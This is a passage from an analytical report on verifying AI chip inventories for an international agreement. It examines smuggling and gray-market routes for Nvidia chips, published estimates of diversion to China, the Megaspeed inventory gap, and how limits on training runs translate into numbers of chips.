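The dispute lost much of its importance because the treaty banned the whole class of missile. After May 1991, a single SS-20 anywhere would have been a violation, whatever the original number. A hidden force would also have needed launchers, trained crews, maintenance, and flight tests to confirm that the missiles still worked, and those tests would have been hard to conceal. An AI agreement that allowed millions of chips to remain in civilian use would have neither advantage. Inspectors who found a chip would have to check the register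 to tell whether it was a violation, and a hidden cluster could run indoors without anything like a flight test.

Inspectors could settle South Africa's account because they had detailed records from the time and access to the places where they could check them. The US government had the access but lacked good early measurements. In North Korea, inspectors obtained evidence that the declaration was wrong, but the government refused the access they needed to find out by how much. South Africa was open because it had already given up its weapons and wanted other countries to believe it, whereas a government with a secret cluster would have strong reason to keep inspectors out. Before the first declaration, while no government yet knows which discrepancies inspectors will find, negotiators would therefore need to secure the inspectors' right to see purchase records and visit undeclared sites.

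## Smuggling, resale and gray-market trade

Even an accurate opening declaration would soon go out of date, because chips change hands. A smuggler can take them across a border. An owner can sell them lawfully without updating the register. Dealers can trade them on a gray market, outside the maker's authorised channels. An owner can also keep the chips and rent their computing power to a foreign customer, which moves no chip at all. These flows affect a chip account differently:

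| Flow | Effect on country totals | What the register gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggling across a border | Too high in one country, too low in another | Place, owner and user |
| Unrecorded lawful resale inside a country | None | Owner and user, often the site |
| Gray-market sale of undeclared chips | None, since the total was already too low | The chips have no entry |
| Remote rental | None | User only |

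### What each flow looks like

In a small smuggling case, prosecutors in Florida alleged that two men used a fake real-estate company in Tampa as a front for shipping Nvidia chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia (Fortune, 2026). They said 400 A100s, an older Nvidia model, went to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement disrupted two further attempts, which involved ten supercomputers with H100s and 50 separate H200s.

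Lawful resale can look the same as smuggling to an outside observer. In April 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese buyers, including the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had obtained restricted Nvidia chips from 11 little-known retailers. Its reporters could not determine whether the retailers had sold stock from before the United States tightened its rules in November 2023. If they had, there may have been no smuggling, but a register that still listed the first buyer would be wrong about who held the chips.

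Selling export-controlled chips is not illegal inside China, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), so dealers there can trade fairly openly. In November 2026 sellers were offering servers with Nvidia's B300, a newer chip that the United States bars from China, for up to $3.4 million, five to six times the US price, according to Ferreira's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (2026). A sale between two companies in Shenzhen does not change the number of chips in China, or the account if neither company has declared them.

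INF Tech, a Shanghai startup developing AI for finance and health, reportedly gained remote access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips by renting computing power from an Indonesian company with 32 racks of servers. 3DTested's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* attributes this account to a Wall Street Journal investigation. The arrangement was legal. By February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* had called cloud access "a path of least resistance" for restricted entities seeking to get around controls on physical exports.

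The US rule of November 2026 on remote access aims to close that path. BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, describes it as aligning remote access with the existing controls on shipments. But closing one route can push trade into another. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that thousands of B300s went up for sale after the rule, and that a business called GPU Mart attributed a surge in sales to the rule. If a data center in Malaysia lost its Chinese customers and quietly sold its servers, chips that had been at their recorded location would go missing.

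### One smuggled chip, two discrepancies

Suppose Malaysia's register lists 50,000 chips and China's lists 1,000,000. Smugglers then take 5,000 chips from Malaysia to China, and nobody updates either register.

| | Malaysia | China | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips on the register | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,050,000 |
| Chips actually present | 45,000 | 1,005,000 | 1,050,000 |
| Chip gap if inspectors saw every chip | 5,000 | −5,000 | 0 |

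Malaysia has a shortfall and China has an undeclared surplus of the same size, so the two cancel and the world total is still right.

In practice, inspectors would probably see only the shortage in Malaysia. The buyer would hide the 5,000 chips, so inspectors in China would count 1,000,000 chips and report a gap of zero. A government that looked only at national gaps would therefore suspect Malaysia rather than China, where the chips are. Whether Malaysia or China would be legally responsible for the smuggling is a separate question.

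The shortage appears in the account of the last party to register the chips. In the Florida case, if an importer in Thailand had registered the 400 A100s before they moved on, Thailand's account would have been 400 chips short. If nobody in Thailand had registered them, they would have stayed on the American exporter's books as goods in transit, and the shortage would eventually have appeared in the US account. If the transit country is outside the agreement and keeps no register, the export record is the last record of the chips.

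A Mumbai pharmaceutical company reportedly sold more than 1,000 Dell servers containing H100s to Russian companies between April and August 2024 (Nover, *Middlemen help US chips into China and Russia*). If each server held eight chips, India's account would have been short by more than 8,000 chips, and Russia would have had the same number extra.

Serial numbers could link a chip missing from one account to an extra chip in another. If an inspector found one of Malaysia's missing chips in Shenzhen, its serial number would explain both discrepancies, though not who had moved the chip. But smugglers can also hide a shortage by leaving replicas behind, as prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case.

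### Where knowledge of the buyer ends

Nvidia's chips usually pass through several companies on the way to a user. Nvidia designs the chips and supplies them to server builders such as Super Micro, Dell and Hewlett Packard Enterprise. Large customers often buy directly from these builders, while smaller ones buy from a reseller, which may have bought from a distributor.

Each company knows its own customer but may not know who buys from that customer. Tom's Hardware argues that a manufacturer can track its immediate customers and perhaps the buyers after them, but that following every product to its final user would be too expensive and might drive away legitimate clients.

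Smugglers exploit this limit by placing their own company at the point where checks stop. In the indictment unsealed in December 2026, prosecutors allege that the defendants placed orders through companies that obscured the real buyers, according to Verilumia's *U.S. indictment alleges $2.5 billion Nvidia diversion to China* (2026). A Chinese buyer can also hide the chips in a large order. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), from C4ADS, a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, describes restricted Nvidia chips in large orders that covered many products and vendors.

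Large orders get more scrutiny, but that scrutiny is not always aimed at detecting smuggling. A broker who called himself William arranged a $120 million order of 2,400 H100s for a Chinese electrical appliance company. The order was large enough to trigger a mandatory site inspection by Nvidia staff to check that the customer had installed the equipment properly. Epoch AI lists the order among its smuggling cases despite the inspection. Splitting the order among several resellers might have avoided the inspection.

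### The CNAS estimate for 2024

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made the first detailed public estimate of AI chip smuggling into China in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into the country in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000.

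Grunewald and Fist used a Monte Carlo simulation. The computer picks a random value from a plausible range for each uncertain input, such as the number of front companies or the size of an order, and multiplies the inputs to get a total. It repeats this many times, and the spread of the totals shows how uncertain the estimate is. They modeled two routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in third countries and send them on to China. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies abroad, buy large numbers of chips directly from server builders or chip makers, and re-export some of them.

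The ranges came partly from reporting by six news outlets. Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Where sellers stated how many chips they had, the average was about 1,200 for server listings and 400 for single-card listings. That implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024.

The listings are a weak check on the median estimate of 140,000 chips. They show stock at one moment, while the estimate covers a year's flow. Two dealers may have advertised the same chips, or chips they did not yet have, and chips sold privately would not have appeared. Grunewald and Fist call the data patchy and probably unreliable. The evidence makes a trade of only a few hundred chips very hard to believe, but it does not distinguish well between 50,000 and 300,000.

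### Epoch's count of known cases

In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese customers rent abroad.

Epoch reached this figure by two routes. A smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain somewhere and reach a buyer in China, so analysts can try to measure the flow at either end. The first route starts with public allegations of diversion from 2024 and 2025:

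| Case | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | about 29,000 | about 28,000 |
| Epoch's total | about 157,000 | about 282,000 |

The columns do not add up exactly because Epoch rounded some figures. Two cases account for about 90% of the computing power, so the total depends heavily on how Epoch interprets them.

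The actual number of smuggled chips could be higher or lower than the alleged total of almost 300,000. The total includes only cases that became public, but courts have not tested most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. The Super Micro indictment involves $2.5 billion worth of servers but explicitly places only $510 million worth in China. It also alleges that "most" of the servers went there, so Epoch assumes a value between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion. Epoch's range for Megaspeed is zero to 50,000 chips.

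Epoch considers it "almost certain" that the true total is above 300,000. That is slightly stronger than its model supports, because the model's 90% interval starts at 290,000, which normally leaves a 5% chance of a lower figure.

To get from known cases to all cases, Epoch has to guess what share of diversion investigators and journalists have discovered. A simplified version of the calculation shows how much depends on this guess. Taking the middle of Epoch's ranges for the two large cases and adding the smaller ones gives about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch assumes that the reporting is about 80% accurate, which reduces this to 152,000. Dividing by the share detected gives the total:

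| Share of diversion detected | Implied total, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch's full simulation varies all the inputs at once and gives a median of 530,000 for this route, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Almost all of that spread comes from uncertainty about the detection rate. Epoch gives a range of 10–80% for this rate in its main text and 10–60% in a note, with a median of about 25% in both.

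Epoch based its 25% detection rate on estimates that investigators detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It argues that chip smuggling resembles fraud more than drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender can reveal years of earlier deals. The comparison is sensible, but nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. If the real rate were 12.5%, the estimate of smuggled chips would double.

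Epoch treated Megaspeed and the unnamed company that bought the Super Micro servers as separate, but in the December 2026 indictment, prosecutors allege that a Chinese executive in the Super Micro case was working on behalf of Megaspeed (PBS News, *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips*, 2026). The two cases could still involve different chips. If they overlapped completely, Epoch's total for alleged smuggling would fall from 282,000 to about 171,000.

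### Epoch's count of vendors

The second route starts with dealers in China. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2024 that more than 70 distributors were selling restricted chips online, and the paper had been in contact with 25 of them. The New York Times found a similar number in August. One vendor told Times reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order for 2,000.

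Epoch estimates the number of smuggled chips by multiplying the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells. For 2024 it assumes between 38 and 150 vendors, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Values near the middle of both ranges on a logarithmic scale, 75 vendors and 1,600 chips each, give 120,000 chips. Epoch thinks that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through these vendors and the rest go straight to users. Dividing by 0.82 gives a total of about 146,000, which is close to the CNAS median, as expected given that Epoch took most of these ranges from CNAS.

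Epoch widens its range for 2025 to 20 to 200 vendors because fewer journalists reported vendor numbers. It also allows for much larger dealers between April and July, when the US government was blocking sales of the H20. The Financial Times reported sales of more than $1 billion in smuggled chips during those months, including almost $400 million by one seller, Gate of the Era.

Epoch also had to decide how correlated the vendors' sales were. If it treated each vendor's volume as independent, unusually large and small vendors would mostly cancel out, and the total would look more certain than it is. If it assumed all vendors had the same unknown average, nothing would cancel and the range would be implausibly wide. Epoch chose a model between the two. Plutonium accounting has a similar distinction between random and systematic errors, but an accountant can test a scale to find out which kind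 of error it has.

This method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch combines the two methods by averaging their simulated results, with more weight on the diversion cases. The combined range starts at 290,000, above the low end of either method's range. Averaging narrows the range because errors in one method can offset errors in the other. But both methods rely on some of the same journalism, and five cases appear on both lists. If the same mistake affects both, the combined range understates the uncertainty.

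### How far the estimates agree

ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents, which it published before Epoch's, is well within Epoch's interval. Epoch compares the medians by year, using CNAS for 2024 and ChinaTalk for 2025:

| | CNAS and ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| Chips, both years | 378,000 | 466,000 |
| H100-equivalents, both years | 452,000 | 663,000 |

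The yearly figures do not sum to the totals because they are medians of uncertain quantities, which generally do not add up. Epoch's estimate is 23% higher than ChinaTalk's in number of chips and 47% higher in computing power. The gap in computing power is larger because Epoch estimates that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were from the newer Blackwell generation, while ChinaTalk assumed more H100s.

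The agreement between the three estimates is less reassuring because they are not independent. ChinaTalk projected the CNAS figure for 2024 forward, and Epoch modeled its vendor route on the CNAS work, so the three are more like successive versions of one estimate, with new cases added. None of them estimates how many smuggled chips are in China today. Chips that have left China again should be counted in another country's total, and one dealer in Shenzhen claimed to sell to Russians and Iranians too, according to Stan.

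### What documents and prices add

C4ADS (2026) counted only chips that it could find in documents. In Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026, it found universities and research institutions buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, it found 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China.

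The universities paid about $30,000 per chip. At that price, the 50 shipments would contain about 450 chips, bringing the total C4ADS documented to roughly 500, or about 0.1% of Epoch's estimate of 466,000. The two results are compatible because C4ADS looked at a narrow set of records and says its findings almost certainly understate the flow. Its work is good evidence that particular routes exist, but it doesn't independently support a total in the hundreds of thousands, which still depends on the two large cases and the reports about dealers.

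Epoch's cases suggest that smuggled chips sold for perhaps 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, while the B300 servers on offer in Shenzhen in November 2026 cost five to six times the US price. The higher markup may mean that controls were making chips scarcer, but it may also reflect strong demand for one new model, and asking prices can be higher than what buyers pay. It also makes smuggling more tempting. At five times the purchase price, smugglers who lost two of every three shipments would still take in more than they spent on the hardware, before paying middlemen.

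### Nvidia's position

Nvidia long treated smuggling as marginal. In 2024 it told Reuters that the chips in the Chinese tenders were "a negligible fraction of the products sold worldwide" and had been widely available before the restrictions. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, used to say he was certain that nobody was diverting the company's chips to China, as CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* recounts.

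Huang's position changed in December 2026. In a prepared statement to two House committees, he said that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. But Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, reports that after the interview Gregory Meeks, a senior Democrat, said Huang had agreed under oath that some Nvidia chips had gone to China. Curi (2026), in *Willful blindness*, reports that a Republican chairman likewise said Huang had "recanted" the view that there was little or no smuggling. Tangermann (2026), in *Jensen Huang Admits Selling AI Chips to China Under Oath*, writes that Huang admitted Nvidia itself had smuggled chips, but the testimony cited in the article does not support this claim. Huang said he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny them.

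In November, Nvidia also required partners that rent out its chips abroad to meet a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). Later that month, it promised to keep checking customers' sites after delivery, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Nvidia's older claim and Epoch's estimate are partly compatible. If 660,000 H100-equivalents were diverted, a seller might reasonably call that a small share of its business, since it is only about 3% of the world's stock. But it is also about a third of the computing power in China, which is too much for a rival government to ignore. Nvidia had a commercial interest in the comparison with world stock, and Huang gave no figure in his testimony that would help to choose between Epoch's high and low estimates.

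### Why more careful counting does not narrow the range

Plutonium accountants can reduce their uncertainty by testing an instrument on a sample of known weight, seeing how far off it is and correcting later readings. Analysts of chip smuggling can't check their estimates this way, because they don't know the true size of any past flow of smuggled chips and so can't tell how much of it investigators missed.

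Better evidence about known cases would only slightly improve estimates of the total number of chips smuggled. Even if courts established that the public cases involved exactly 200,000 H100-equivalents, a detection rate anywhere between 10% and 80% would put the total between 250,000 and 2 million. That eightfold range comes entirely from uncertainty about the detection rate.

The detection rate can also change because smugglers, unlike plutonium in a tank, respond to attempts to detect them. They can use new front companies, move to another transit country or ship smaller lots, so a rate that analysts estimated from 2025 cases might be wrong for 2027.

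Epoch's interval describes how unsure analysts are about other people's secret dealings, so inspectors cannot use it as they would use sigma-MUF, which can be tested by repeated measurements at an honest plant. If inspectors excused any discrepancy within the interval, a cheating government could hide more than a million H100-equivalents.

Comparing serial numbers is one way to measure the detection rate instead of guessing it. Epoch cannot tell how many of the chips that the Financial Times found on sale in 2025 came from the Super Micro scheme, because nobody has published lists of serial numbers to compare. Suppose investigators could read the serial numbers of 1,000 smuggled chips on the Chinese gray market, and 250 of them belonged to known schemes. The detection rate would be about 25%, with a sampling error of about 3 percentage points, and the estimate of total smuggling would have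 a far narrower range. This assumes that the 1,000 chips are typical of all smuggled chips, which is doubtful because chips that go straight to a user never reach a dealer. Investigators would also need the serial numbers from the known schemes and sellers who let them read the labels.

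## The Megaspeed inventory, a real gap in a chip count

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, is probably the best-documented case of a gap between the AI chips on record and the chips found. It kept its Nvidia servers in Southeast Asian data centers, and its customers included Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Renting to them was generally legal. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, cites two figures from Bloomberg's reporting. Megaspeed's recorded imports between 2023 and November 2025 totaled at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion. When Nvidia inspected the company's sites in late 2025, it found about 86,000.

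| Entry in the chip balance | Chips |
|---|---|
| Opening stock, start of 2023 | assumed to be zero |
| Imports, 2023 to November 2025 | at least 136,000 |
| Exports, returns and scrap | no published figure |
| Chips Nvidia found | about 86,000 |
| Chip gap if nothing left the account | about 50,000 |

The gap is 37% of the recorded imports, too much for ordinary breakdowns to explain. At a permanent failure rate of 2% a year, Megaspeed would have lost about 8,000 chips even if all 136,000 had been running for three years.

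### Who looked, and when

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to a joint statement with the Justice Department (summarized in Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed*, 2026). Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told lawmakers that US authorities first asked Nvidia for records late that year (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed*, 2026). In February 2025, Singapore's police and customs began investigating Megaspeed and several other companies over suspected false declarations in server purchases. The servers had gone through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether someone had then sent them on.

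In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June. US officials also made an in-person check at Megaspeed in Singapore that month with local police, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). US officials found export-controlled chips still in their boxes at a data center in Malaysia. Senator Cotton's office (2025) cited that discovery, reported in a New York Times investigation, in a letter asking the Commerce Department to investigate the company. The published chip counts come from trade records and from Nvidia, not from these official visits.

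Huang described an earlier, less successful attempt to inspect the stock when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. He said some of Megaspeed's equipment was still boxed and that Nvidia met resistance when it tried to examine certain units. Teter then stopped shipments and told Huang afterwards, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026). At the hearing, Huang could not say whether Nvidia had reported its concerns to the Commerce Department at the time.

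The resistance is some evidence against Megaspeed, though it's hard to know how much. A company may refuse to open sealed servers because it fears damage or wants to protect a customer's secrets. Nvidia has also given another reason for the break. In 2026 Teter told a White House official that Nvidia had stopped doing business with Megaspeed because of bad publicity about one of its executives, according to a person familiar with the call cited in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Both reasons could be true, but only the resistance is evidence about where the chips were.

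### What Nvidia said it found

Nvidia carried out its late-2025 audit at the US government's request, and its public descriptions of the result have changed. In mid-November 2025 it told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. In December, when Bloomberg was asking about the missing 50,000, Nvidia said it had checked more warehouses and that the missing hardware was there. It did not say how many chips those warehouses held. By October 2026 it was saying that it had identified "substantially" all of the chips. In November Huang said that Nvidia had "counted every one", and Senator Elizabeth Warren raised that claim with him at the December hearing, as International Business Times UK's *'I Counted Every One of Those Chips'* (2026) recounts.

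"Substantially all" and "every one" are different results. If Nvidia failed to find 1% of the 136,000 chips, 1,360 are missing. If it failed to find 5%, 6,800 are missing, worth about $230 million at the average price of the recorded imports. A count of every chip would produce a total and a list of serial numbers and sites, but Nvidia has published neither.

The accounts also differ on what Nvidia was counting. In Grunewald's account, Nvidia looked for 136,000 chips and couldn't find 50,000 of them, which is a gap between records and physical chips. In Stanciuc's account, Nvidia gave US officials a count of the chips that its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed, and that count was 50,000 lower than the customs data, so the gap is between two sets of records.

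The second version would explain how Nvidia could report in November 2025 that everything was in place. If its list contained only 86,000 chips, inspectors could have found all of them and still counted 50,000 fewer than the import total. Nvidia sells much of its hardware through server builders, so its list could plausibly have been incomplete. This is a guess, but if it is right, the inspection had the same weakness as one based on an incomplete opening declaration.

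### Problems on the import side

The 136,000 figure is a total of recorded imports, and a proper book inventory would subtract everything that left. Nvidia says the Commerce Department has let it send Megaspeed parts and replacement components since the sales ban. If some of these were whole chip modules, each would add one to the import total, and the faulty module sent back would have to be subtracted. The same server could also be counted twice, first in Singapore's records and then in Malaysia's. Megaspeed operates through several companies in both countries and in Thailand, and a transfer between two of them could look like a new purchase.

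Timing may explain a large part of the gap. Megaspeed brought at least 17,544 GB300s, a newer Nvidia chip, into Malaysia in November 2025, the same month Nvidia said its checks had found everything. Malaysian trade records value these chips at about $787 million. If they are among the 136,000 and arrived after the inspectors' visits, they would account for about a third of the missing 50,000, leaving roughly 32,500. The delivery and inspection dates would settle this, but neither are public.

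The GB300s also arrived five months after Nvidia says it stopped all sales and shipments to Megaspeed. The Commerce and Justice Departments' statement supports Nvidia's date for the ban. The chips could have come from server builders or resellers that had bought them earlier, in which case Nvidia's ban had not stopped new chips from reaching Megaspeed. The ban is harder to reconcile with Nvidia's statement to Bloomberg in November 2025 that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and the government had said no.

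The reasons so far suggest that 136,000 is too high, but Megaspeed's internal documents suggest that it may be much too low. They record $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware, almost three times the value of the known imports, according to a Reuters investigation summarized in International Business Times' *Reuters* (2026). That would buy about 390,000 chips at the average price of the recorded imports, or about 300,000 at the higher price of the GB300s. Both figures are upper limits on Megaspeed's stock, since the contracts may include networking equipment, orders that the ban cancelled, and the same goods passing between related companies. But if Megaspeed received even half of the hardware, its true book inventory would be well above 136,000, and finding all 136,000 chips would still leave others unaccounted for.

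### Two operators who deny having the servers

Nvidia told US officials that it had visited eight data center operators. Two of the eight said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia declined to comment on this to Bloomberg.

This casts some doubt on the 86,000 as well as the 50,000. If the two operators' sites held an average share of the chips Nvidia found, about 21,500 are in question. There are innocent explanations. An operator may know its tenant by another name, since Megaspeed has subsidiaries called Speedmatrix and MSFusion and has used the name 7Road International. The servers may have moved after Nvidia's visit, or Nvidia may have given officials an inaccurate list of operators. Leases and the data centers' delivery logs would show which explanation is right. If they showed that no Megaspeed company had ever had equipment at either site, Nvidia would have to explain what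 its staff had counted there.

### Explanations that fit the same gap

At least seven explanations could produce a gap of 50,000, and several may be true at once.

| Explanation | Where the chips would be | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Boxed stock | In Megaspeed's warehouses | Opened boxes with the missing serial numbers |
| Unvisited sites | Running in other data centers | Leases and power bills from before the audit |
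| Late arrivals | At declared sites | Delivery papers dated after the inspections |
| Customs errors | Nowhere, because the records counted some chips twice | The same serial numbers in two import entries |
| Returns | With Nvidia or a server builder | The manufacturer's repair records |
| Lawful resale | With another company | A contract, and a buyer who can show the chips |
| Smuggling | In China | A missing serial number on a chip in China |

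Electricity use can help distinguish between some of these possibilities. *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that by December 2025 US officials had noticed Megaspeed was importing more hardware than its disclosed data centers could run. Grunewald calculates that $2.5 billion worth of servers in another case would have needed over 100 megawatts. At the same ratio, Megaspeed's 136,000 chips would need more than 180 megawatts, and the missing 50,000 would need almost 70. A data center of that size has a grid connection and a large power bill, so investigators could find out fairly easily whether Megaspeed had one that Nvidia never visited.

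The mismatch is consistent with both boxed stock and smuggling, because neither a chip stored in a Malaysian warehouse nor one smuggled to Shenzhen uses Megaspeed's electricity. The boxes that US officials saw in Malaysia show that Megaspeed did store unused chips. However, 50,000 chips at the average import price cost about $1.7 billion, which is a lot for a rental company to leave idle. A shortage of data center space might explain the delay in installing them, in which case Megaspeed should have leases or construction contracts for the space it was waiting for.

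Finding the chips late also doesn't show where they were before. If Nvidia's staff saw 50,000 chips in additional warehouses in December 2025, Megaspeed could have moved them there from anywhere after learning that they were missing. It could even have shown some of the chips from the first inspection again. Comparing serial numbers from both visits would show whether it did, and dated warehouse receipts would help show when the chips arrived. Inspectors would also need to have opened the boxes and tested the contents, given the replica servers in the Super Micro case.

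If Megaspeed sold 10,000 chips to a company in Malaysia, its own inventory would be 10,000 short whether the buyer lawfully kept them or smuggled them to China. Malaysia is investigating whether AI hardware imported by a Megaspeed subsidiary later left the country, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Malaysian export records would show chips resold openly abroad, but smugglers could have declared the servers as other goods.

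### The seller as inspector

Nvidia was well qualified to count these chips because it knows what its products look like inside and can compare serial numbers with factory records. But it had also helped to supply the customer it was inspecting. If it had found that thousands of chips had gone to China, it would have faced questions about its own sales checks, and the US government would have had a reason to tighten controls on its business. Nvidia also needed Megaspeed's permission to enter, which Huang says Megaspeed had earlier been reluctant to give.

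Unnamed officials told the New York Times that Nvidia's general counsel approached Commerce Department investigators in August 2025, and that the case later moved to the Justice Department at that department's request (Public Trust Tracker, *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*, 2026). The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book". Even if it did, the government relied on Nvidia, the seller, for the main physical count while also asking for Nvidia's records.

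An independent check, like the IAEA's own measurements at a plutonium plant, would have taken little work here. If 50,000 of 136,000 chips were missing, officials who asked to see seven chips, chosen at random by serial number, would have had a 96% chance of finding at least one missing. They would have needed a complete list of serial numbers from the server builders and the power to enter any site within a day or two.

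### The investigation and the promised census

Megaspeed denies smuggling chips. On 12 November 2026 it announced that it had hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips and verify its compliance with export controls, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). No result had appeared by early December. Megaspeed is paying for the census, so the firm is also an interested party. The census could still be useful if the firm started from the suppliers' sales records instead of Megaspeed's inventory and gave investigators the serial numbers to check. A certified total alone would add little to what Nvidia has already said.

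On 16 November the Justice and Commerce Departments confirmed that the Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation. They promised to act against Megaspeed for any criminal conduct "that may have occurred", which leaves open whether any did. Singapore's police had concluded in February 2026 that they had insufficient evidence of an offense by Megaspeed's former chief executive. They also judged that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in the company, but neither finding establishes where the servers went.

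A week after the joint statement, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, so they now need a license for American technology and should expect to be refused. In the rule, the department cites a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the department does not say a diversion took place. The listing therefore doesn't settle what happened to the 50,000 chips.

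Huang's testimony doesn't settle it either. He told House lawmakers in writing that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed did not divert chips to China. Two days later he told the Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). The statements are compatible because the second was about smuggling in general.

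The indictment that New York prosecutors unsealed on 8 December goes further and alleges that some servers went to China on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. Even if a court accepts this, those servers may not be the missing ones. Servers that another company bought and sent to China for Megaspeed might never have entered Megaspeed's import records, so they would be in neither the 136,000 nor the 86,000. The same applies to a larger allegation that Grunewald relays from The Information, that a former Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips to China through Chinese companies. At least 104,000 of those could not have come from the recorded imports. Megaspeed could therefore have been involved in smuggling even if it accounted for every chip in the customs data, and a failure to account for thousands would not prove that it had smuggled any.

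## How large a gap in a chip count would matter

The 50,000 Megaspeed chips that may be missing amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents. How much that should worry another government depends on what someone could do with them. For plutonium, inspectors use a fixed amount of 8 kg, which might be enough for one bomb. Governments have not agreed on such an amount for chips, but any limit on the size of AI training runs implies one.

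### From a training limit to a number of chips

Proposals usually measure a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40% of that speed. In a day, one H100 then performs:

10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^19 operations

A run of 10^24 operations therefore takes about 29,000 chip-days, where a chip-day is one chip running for one day. A run of 10^27 operations takes 1,000 times as many, so 100,000 chips would need about 290 days.

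| Size of training run | Chip-days | H100s to finish in 30 days | H100s to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 29,000 | 960 | 80 |
| 10^25 operations | 290,000 | 9,600 | 800 |
| 10^27 operations | 29 million | 960,000 | 80,000 |

The number of missing chips that matters depends on how long they could run before anyone found them. Under a limit of 10^24 operations, about 960 chips would be enough to reach the limit if inspectors took a month to find a hidden cluster, but only about 80 would be enough if they took a year. Nuclear inspectors can set the amount that matters separately from the deadline for detecting its loss, because 8 kg of plutonium is enough for a bomb however long the thief has had it. Unlike the plutonium used in a bomb, chips can also be reused, so a cluster that finishes one forbidden run can start another.

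These numbers change with the assumptions. When Scher and colleagues estimate what training runs cost, they assume that chips use 8-bit numbers and run at 50% of full speed. An H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits, so under these assumptions it would do 2.5 times as much work a day as in the table. About 390 H100s, or about 155 of the newer B200s, could then finish a 10^24 run in a month.

### Limits in published proposals

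Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four set numerical limits. Scher's draft treaty bans runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring above 10^22. Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) bans runs above 10^25. Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, both from 2025, ban runs above 10^27 and regulate those above 10^25. The loosest bans allow runs 1,000 times larger than the strictest, so the number of missing chips that would matter also differs by a factor of 1,000.

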